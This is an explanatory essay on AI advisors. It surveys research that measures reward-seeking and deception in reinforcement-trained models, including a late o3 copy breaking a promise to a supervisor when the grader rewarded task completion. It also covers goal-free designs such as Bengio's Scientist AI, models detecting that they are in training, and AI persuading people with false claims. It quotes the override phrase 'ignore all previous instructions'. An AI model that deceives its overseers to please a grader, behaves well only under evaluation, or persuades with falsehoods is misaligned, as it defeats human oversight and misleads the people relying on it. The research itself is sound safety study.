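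Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a given trait more common, and the researchers verified it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The framework can also cover a model that only answers questions, because answers have traits and scores too. But the size of the effect in a particular advisor depends on its graders and tasks, and would have to be measured.

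### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that seeks high marks behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with those beliefs.

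The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a language model to write about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained the models further on these. The documents described what people or graders wanted but never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no example to copy. If the researchers had simply stated the beliefs in a prompt, a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly, because the beliefs were false and often implausible, for instance that OpenAI's leaders insist on double quotation marks in computer code.

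Early trials exposed a flaw. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leaders must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore always set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted style A and users wanted style B, and another copy learned the reverse. The result is the difference between two rates:

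(rate of A when the grader wants A) − (rate of A when the grader wants B)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

The team checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training only partly overcame this.

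The main experiment used four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a long run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early copies to the late ones. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either of them against EU law, the results changed comparatively little across the copies. This is good evidence that the change was specific to the grader, since a copy that had only become better at absorbing documents should have responded more strongly to every authority.

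Choosing one style of quotation marks over another is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep that promise or break it to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done |
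|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early copy and by almost 70 in the late one. In one example the researchers selected, the late copy's written reasoning included a reminder that the leaders would treat a broken commitment as a failure, followed by a prediction that the grader's tests would fail an honest refusal. The copy then went ahead with what it called "explicit deception".

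The promise task resembled situations in the invented documents, which may have made the connection unusually easy to make. But the same difference between early and late copies appeared in a second task, where the model had to falsify reports to a regulator to succeed. The documents also made the early copy break fewer promises whichever belief they taught, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. This effect lowers both figures in the early row but doesn't explain the wide gap in the late row.

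Models that had learned to cheat gave similar results. Redwood Research had separately trained versions of two models to exploit flaws in tests. On a question of programming style unrelated to cheating, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the figures were 15 and 2. Learning to cheat increased both models' attention to the grader, but by very different amounts.

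Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from the internal activity of other models. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

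### When the only output is an answer

Of the tasks in these experiments, the short programming problems are the most like an advisor's work. The model receives a question and answers with code, without using tools or taking further steps. The rise in siding with the grader was among the clearest on these problems, so a system can seek reward through a single answer. But the model may have picked up the habit during longer tasks in training, so the experiment can't show whether training on single answers alone would have produced it.

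The experiment compares more reinforcement learning with less, rather than learning from reward with learning to predict, because even the earliest copy of o3 had already gone through some reinforcement learning. A direct test would start from a model that had only learned to predict text. Researchers would train one copy on good answers written by people and another on rewards for its own answers, then give both the same invented documents. Such a starting model may be hard to find. Lambert doubts whether a "true base model", with almost no trained ability to reason in writing, still exists, because developers now include worked reasoning in the earlier stages of training. If reward-trained models wrote some of that reasoning, a copy trained only to predict could pick up their habits by imitation.

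A reward-seeking advisor could do harm even without any power to act. Suppose that in training, graders gave water plans higher marks when the summaries were short and confident, and tended to mark down plans with visible drawbacks. When asked about 2060, the advisor might then leave out the district that would lose its supply. It would still mention the district in a safety test if it expected the test to reward candour. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model can do well on evaluations for the same reason it does well in training. They add that more varied examples may not help, since a model that correctly predicts what each grader wants gets full marks on those too.

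This is still far from a machine that gathers money and resists being switched off. A system that wants a high mark for the answer it is now writing gains little from resources it could use next year. A system with an aim that extends beyond the current answer would have more reason to gather them, and might also seek high marks to protect that aim, for instance by giving developers no reason to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both kinds of system as reward-seeking, because both do what they believe the grader wants while a grader is there.

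## Designs meant to keep an advisor free of goals

An advisor can pick up an aim that nobody chose, either because training rewarded that aim or because the advisor learned from the writing of people who had aims of their own. Researchers have proposed designs meant to prevent this. Drexler would divide the work among many narrow systems. Paul Christiano would have a machine consider only its next step. Yoshua Bengio would train a machine only to estimate what is true.

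### Many bounded services

Drexler described his design, Comprehensive AI Services, in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Each service takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex gives the example of a translation service that is better than any human translator and can handle puns in several languages, but only turns one text into another. It wouldn't even have the goal of getting better at translating. Other services might design rockets or run election campaigns, but the campaign service couldn't design a rocket.

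Drexler's reasoning rests partly on a comparison between evolution and engineering. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Evolution also produced a single general intelligence with drives, and Drexler saw no need for engineers to do the same. The AI services he proposed wouldn't improve themselves. Some would help with AI research, but people would still apply the results and build the next system.

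One objection to these designs is that services joined together may behave like an agent. Suppose one service forecasts the town's demand for water, another chooses the cheapest plan, and a third sets the pumps. If engineers link them in a loop that runs every morning on the latest meter readings, the loop will pursue a goal that none of the services has. It will hold the reservoir near its target and correct for whatever disturbs it.

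According to Alexander, Drexler accepted that people could in theory automate every part of AI research, but thought this would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. He also assumed that somebody would eventually build a self-improving agent, and hoped that services for detecting anomalies, planning strategy and designing weapons would by then help people contain it. This reply is about how likely people are to join services up, and it seems too optimistic for cases like the reservoir, where a water company would save money by closing the loop. It helps, though, that the engineers wrote the loop's target into an ordinary program, where anyone with access can read it.

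A reader of the review worried about services that keep learning after release, because their outputs can affect the data they learn from next. David Krueger, then a doctoral student working on this topic, replied that receiving feedback and having influence don't automatically give a system the goal of using that influence to get better feedback later. He thought designers could build "myopic" systems, which give no weight to the future. But he took seriously the possibility that a system could become an agent even if nobody intended it to.

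Alexander's first doubt was about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such tasks might need a machine with a broad model of the world that could learn as it went, but maintained that the machine would still be providing a service. This removes one of his two limits, narrow knowledge, and leaves only the requirement that the service stay within the task it receives. Developers have since moved towards broader systems too. In 2019 separate systems translated text and played Go, while a single language model can now translate, write programs and plan deliveries.

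### Approval of the next step

Christiano's design limits how far ahead the machine's preferences reach. In an essay on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, he called such systems "act-based" and described three versions. An approval-directed system takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take.

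Suppose an approval-directed program is working on the town's water supply. It considers three next steps and predicts how the council would rate each one out of ten. Asking the engineers for missing pipe records gets 8, drafting a plan now gets 6, and closing the valve to a district gets 1. The program asks for the records and then faces a new choice. Its scores don't directly measure the level of the reservoir in 2060. The council cares about that level, which is why it would approve of looking for the records. Preventing its own shutdown also wouldn't improve the program's score unless the council would approve of the steps involved.

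Christiano expected this approach to withstand mistakes, because a machine needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't approve of being killed. He compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the middle of a large crater of "good enough" interpretations. A machine that lands anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do without manipulating the answer, and over time the user could guide it to the middle.

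Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn the wrong general rule. For instance, it could infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, apply a notion of utility slightly different from theirs, and rank an act that killed them as the best. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of human approval. He conceded that it might seem obvious only because humans are good at predicting each other, so the question was how easily a machine would detect the error.

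Ryan Carey, another commenter, pointed out that the answer depends on how the machine chooses. Suppose it can take a million acts and badly overrates ten of them, predicting more approval for them than for any good act. If it picks at random, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking one of the ten, but if it always takes the act with the highest predicted approval, it is certain to pick one. Christiano's crater therefore protects a machine that acts roughly as people do much better than one that searches hard for the highest predicted approval.

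The design is also limited by its user's foresight. If the council can't see why buying land upstream would help in 2060, the program won't recommend it, however good the idea. Christiano saw this limit as a necessary tradeoff for robustness, and concluded that users would have to be roughly as intellectually capable as their machines. He thought this might be realistic, because users could get help from other act-based systems, delegate to people they trust, and take days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society had become perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

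An act-based advisor usually acts by giving answers, and users may approve of a false one, such as a promise that vitamins will cure them. Their approval is a safe guide only when they understand an answer well enough to reject it if it is false.

Christiano also admitted that he couldn't say exactly what makes a preference "narrow". A chess player can have preferences about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, or about the respect winning would bring. Nobody has shown where along that range a mistake stops being harmless.

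### Averaging over theories

In *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed building machines that suggest scientific theories but have no goals and don't act in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, develops this into a design with two parts. The first, a world model, takes in observations and produces weighted theories that could explain them. Each theory is a set of causal statements in ordinary or formal language. The second, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right.

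The weights follow Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities in light of evidence. If T is a theory and D is the data, then:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

The first factor on the right is the theory's prior, its weight before anyone looks at the data. The prior halves with every extra bit (binary digit) that it takes to write the theory down, so simpler theories start ahead. The second factor is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. To answer a question, the machine averages over every theory:

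P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

X is the question and Y the proposed answer. The formula assumes that asking X isn't itself evidence for or against any theory.

Suppose a town may take its water from a different river, and X asks whether this would put dangerous amounts of lead in the tap water. Under theory A, the mineral coating inside the old lead pipes survives the change, while under theory B the new water dissolves it. Theory A is one bit shorter, so its prior is twice as large. The town's past measurements had a 7 per cent chance of occurring if A is true and 6 per cent if B is true. Multiplying the relative priors by these chances gives 2 × 7 = 14 for A and 1 × 6 = 6 for B, so their weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

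| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the coating survives | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B: the coating dissolves | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.127 |

The averaged answer is 12.7 per cent. A machine that relied only on its favoured theory would report 1 per cent. If the council rejects any plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm, it would approve the change at 1 per cent and reject it at 12.7 per cent.

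Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training often makes networks overconfident. When two explanations fit the data equally well, a network that assigns all the probability to one scores as well as a network that divides it between them. They would instead average over the plausible explanations, and do the same with the plausible readings of an instruction. If an action is dangerous under only one plausible reading of a safety rule, that reading still adds to the estimated risk.

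*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two theories fit the data equally well, the machine averages over them, because it has no goal of settling the matter by experiment. The council can still ask it which test would best separate the theories, and then carry out that test by running the new water through a single old pipe.

No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues would train it largely on made-up cases generated by the world model. They compare this to Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. But people already knew the rules of Go, while the Scientist AI has to learn its world model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally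 done less well when the machine must learn the model. Researchers had so far used the proposed methods only for short theories in particular fields.

### Why Bengio expects no hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues draw on work by Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark to divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the things a system can do) and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to cause a loss of control. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals, and it can only give probabilities.

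One definition of goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is not if its training only fits the evidence, but it is if the training penalizes mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

One reason to expect no hidden goal in the inference machine is that each question has a single correct answer, given the data and the prior. A chatbot asked to summarise a report could produce any of thousands of acceptable summaries, and an unwanted preference could affect which one it writes. A perfectly trained inference machine would have no such freedom, but real training will only come close to perfect, so some room for other behaviour remains.

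The system also has no memory between questions, which its designers expect to make long-term plans harder to sustain. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because an advisor with a hidden aim could work out its plan afresh each time if its questions contained enough information about the world. A chess program can play a coherent game this way, looking only at the current board. It is more important to keep such an aim from forming, which depends on what the system learns from and how its developers score it.

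### Recording who said what

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI. LawZero announced its launch on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). Its researchers have since changed the design's parts and worked out how to prepare its training data.

LawZero proposes "contextualisation" to keep the system from imitating the purposes of the people who wrote its training text. Before training, a program labels every record. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven mathematics count as facts. Everything else becomes a fact about what someone said. For example, "The pipes are sound" becomes "The engineer's report of March 2024 stated that the pipes are sound". The system estimates separately whether the pipes are sound.

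Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas a model trained on labelled data would mainly learn more about the people making them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that the labels would also defeat some familiar tricks, such as a user typing "ignore all previous instructions". The system would record only that somebody wrote those words.

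Labelling alone wouldn't teach a system to estimate the truth, because the system could still learn only to predict what people say. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore also require the system to consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. They expect this to work because one fact can explain many records. If the pipes are leaking, that accounts for the repair bills, the complaints and the engineer's second report, which would otherwise need separate explanations.

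Researchers still have to test this assumption, as the paper makes clear. It seems most plausible where people check their claims against measurements. Where nearly everybody repeats the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, the mistake may explain the records as well as the truth would.

### Training that ignores what the answers do

A part called the Predictor replaced the inference machine. Its developers score it only on how close its probabilities come to the ideal weighted average for a fixed set of data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training, because no score depends on what happens after somebody uses an answer. The rule also bars developers from choosing between versions by how they performed after release. They can add later events to the data for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

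The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its developers ask it what would happen if it gave a certain answer, and separate code then searches for an answer that would stay correct once people had read it. For the bank whose depositors react to forecasts, forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent would both qualify. Programmers write the rule for choosing between them, and can write it to favour the safer one.

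The paper also gives a mathematical version of the condition, with an example that shows its limits. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If a forecaster gives a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the number will go up, that becomes the actual probability, so the forecaster could steer the number by choosing its forecasts. The condition requires the forecaster to treat mirror-image futures alike. The forecaster can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it can keep pushing the number back to zero, which is its own mirror image. How much steering the condition prevents in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there.

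Before anyone sees an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

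Checking answers one at a time can miss risk that builds up gradually. If the limit on each answer let it raise the odds of harm by 10 per cent, fifty answers could raise them about 117-fold. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise this problem and require developers to show separately that the whole series of answers is safe.

### How the safety theorem works

Even with harmless scores, training might happen to produce a dangerous Predictor. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. At any point in training:

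P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability is no more than one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the theorem would give no useful bound.

The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the paper's argument is about why C and R should be small. C should be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training would favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. For R, the paper's example is a mental health chatbot that does severe harm by influencing 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each mistake has a 1 in 100 chance and the mistakes are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

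This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption greatly affects the number, because one mistaken belief can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery might misjudge every one of the 10,000 turns for the same reason. If 1 in 100 Predictors had that belief, the probability would be close to 1 in 100. The paper's appendix adds that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training score.

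The theorem's definition of "dangerous" measures harm by the ideal weighted average for the available data, not by what is true. If no record suggests that river water can dissolve the coating in lead pipes, an honest Predictor may rate a switch to river water as safe, and the theorem won't count the switch as dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, lists honest mistakes and deliberate misuse among the risks it leaves out.

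The announcement also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's training, but the guardrail involves a trade-off because, with a stricter limit, it withholds more of the useful answers as well as more of the dangerous ones.

### Objections and replies

Several objections arise because a real network only approximates the ideal calculation. The Predictor's proponents reply that more computing power should bring it closer to the ideal, whereas current systems have tended to become more deceptive as developers train them with more. Until then, the system can leave a margin for error or decline to answer. If it estimates a 4 per cent chance of harm but could be wrong by 3 points, a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit should withhold the answer. They also argue that an approximation error doesn't by itself give the Predictor a reason to steer anyone.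 This is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but a town that acted on the error could still be harmed.

A related worry is that a system may not report everything it has learned. LawZero's design includes an Explainer, which proposes statements that might support an answer, and a Predictor, which then estimates the probability of each one. A false but convincing explanation should conflict with the system's other probabilities and lower its training score. LawZero acknowledges that this only partly solves the problem, because the network could contain beliefs that never appear in its output.

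Human writing could also re-enter the design through an existing language model. The plan in the 2025 paper was to start with a guardrail made by further training an existing frontier model, and to train a new system from scratch later. The existing model would already have learned from unlabelled text and probably from rewards, so the early version would lack the main protections of the later one. The 2026 paper says the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, although experiments that do so could still provide evidence about the method.

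The other main difficulty is cost. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that these designs differ greatly from the way leading models are usually trained. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that labelled data keep all the information in the original text, so a Predictor could in principle match a language model with the same computing power. They haven't yet tested this.

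Even a Predictor that matched the best models would only estimate the probability of statements already written down. It could estimate the town's chance of having enough water in 2060 if it buys land upstream, but someone must first think of buying the land. Fornasiere and colleagues would leave proposing such ideas to a separate generator. The generator may be creative and even misleading, because the neutral Predictor checks its proposals. They would also stop users from asking what an expert would do in their place, one of the most natural ways to ask for a plan, because the answer could carry over the expert's goals.

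Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents, and say that it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI could do as much at a similar cost. One answer is that the agent finds and carries out a plan, while the Scientist AI judges it, which is often easier than finding it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent checks and controls on the whole system. Bengio sees a larger role for it, and writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he eventually wants to explore how to build safe agents on top of it.

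### What LawZero has produced so far

Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers and describes the system as still under construction. Most of LawZero's published work on the design is theoretical. The 2026 safety case specifies what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished program that achieves it.

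The one experiment on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tested existing language models, not a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching parts of it off or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence had been affected. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that can detect this might be able to infer that it is being trained. If a Predictor could do the same, its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

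Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose tests of the design. Researchers could ask a Predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would make it, and check that it treats these as separate questions. They could also train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for the claim because the search could have missed them.

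## Whether the person who reads the answer can judge it

An advisor with no aim of its own can still be wrong, and one that has learned to give answers that graders like may leave out the most important drawback. Somebody has to notice the problem before acting on the answer, and how likely that is depends on the question. Anyone can check a timetable for clashes in a few minutes. A town can try a price rise in one district before applying it everywhere. But nobody can test a plan for the water supply in 2060 before then, so the council has to judge it largely by the arguments that come with it.

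### Answers with a cheap test

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them takes little time. Computer scientists call P the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, researchers generally think the two classes differ. If so, an advisor can do nearly all the work on some problems, and its users can still check the result themselves.

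Mathematical proofs can be checked more thoroughly than almost any other kind of answer. In November 2026, Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It concerns two calculations on square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with first row a, b and second row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 table has more than two quintillion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in several thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

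VP contains the families of polynomials, such as the determinant, that a computer can evaluate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of operations for the permanent of a large n-by-n table:

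2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

Here c is a constant. Any fixed power nᵏ can be written as 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n, so no fixed power of n is enough. Fortnow adds that the result doesn't settle P versus NP.

Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Anthropic's consists of a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies the proofs considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand. The check also makes the motives of the system that wrote the proof almost irrelevant, because an AI with a hidden aim could not get a false step past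 the checker unless it found a bug in Lean, which has had at least one.

The checker does not check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that omits the word "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

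A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then passes. The definition of VP lets a calculation reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean code had accidentally forbidden this, it would have described a weaker kind of calculation, and a valid proof about that would not have settled Valiant's conjecture. People therefore have to read the definitions, much as the council has to read the constraints before relying on a solver's proof that a plan is the cheapest.

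Reading the definitions usually takes far less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena blog's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores to check it. The theorem's statement fits on two lines. By contrast, the company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since an error in them would probably have made the theorem false. Readers also have to check that the code covers the main result. It did not for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026.

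### Answers that people can try out

The town's engineers estimated that a price rise would save 12 points of water. They could raise the price in one district for three months and read the meters. If the saving there is only 5 points, the council learns about the price rise and about how far to trust the next estimate from the same source.

Early research on how people use AI advice mostly left out this kind of learning. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. People with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better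 of the person or the AI working alone.

The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people managed 55 per cent, and people using the AI reached 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule a machine. Across all the experiments, adding a person to an AI that was better than the person alone reduced performance, with an effect size of 0.54.

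This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can supervise an advisor much more capable than they are. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a council that rejected ten good plans and stopped one that would have contaminated the water would score badly, even though its review was worthwhile. The meta-analysis shows that human review often lowers accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how often review prevents a disaster.

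*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind these results and found that most of the research had overlooked ways to help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Studies that gave people both explanations and feedback tended to find that people and AI did better together than either did alone. Studies that gave explanations without feedback tended to find the opposite. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that feedback caused the improvement.

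*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, one with feedback and one without. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. In the second experiment, students did not see the correct answers.

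Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. People without feedback followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a good record made no difference. This is strong evidence that people can learn which models to trust within a few conversations, but only if they soon find out whether the models were right.

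A town rarely gets such quick feedback. Its price trial takes three months, and new water might take years to dissolve the coating in old pipes. A trial may also differ from the full plan. Residents may put up with a higher price if they know it will last three months, but might vote out a council that made it permanent.

### Answers that people must take on trust

The council can't test a whole plan for 2060 in a trial, but it can check parts of it. It can redo the sums, compare the rainfall figures with its own records and try out one or two measures. It still has to decide whether to believe the forecasts of population, climate and politics that the plan depends on.

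People seem to trust language models a great deal at first. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on the model in the first conversations, and relied on it less only when they saw that it was wrong. In the fourth experiment, where people received feedback, they followed AI advisors 83 per cent of the time and human advisors 65 per cent. A conversation with the model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The models were generally about as persuasive when they argued for a false answer as for a true one. In conversations, true answers were more persuasive only when people had been very confident of their original answer.

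Showing people more of the reasoning may not help them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of cases and participants saw it in simpler or richer displays.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The richer display made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In 100 cases, they would accept about seven more correct answers and two more wrong ones. That is an improvement if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it leaves people worse off if accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good.

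*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, reviews earlier experiments in which other ways of presenting advice did better. Citing sources can help people reject wrong answers, and questions that prompt readers to reason about an answer make them better at spotting flawed claims. People also rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, or when something makes them stop and think. But they tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them think. A company that chooses its advisor's style by customer ratings would therefore tend to remove some of the features that protect its customers.

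### Advisors that argue for their answers

If people judge a long-range plan by the argument for it, a system that argues well can get a bad plan accepted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well current systems argue in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The systems' human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still shifted people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

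AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People had almost no sense of when their partner was making things up, as the share of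 false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied.

Short answers might therefore protect an advisor's readers somewhat, though they also give readers less to check. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but that would not help a council that votes the week after it reads the plan.

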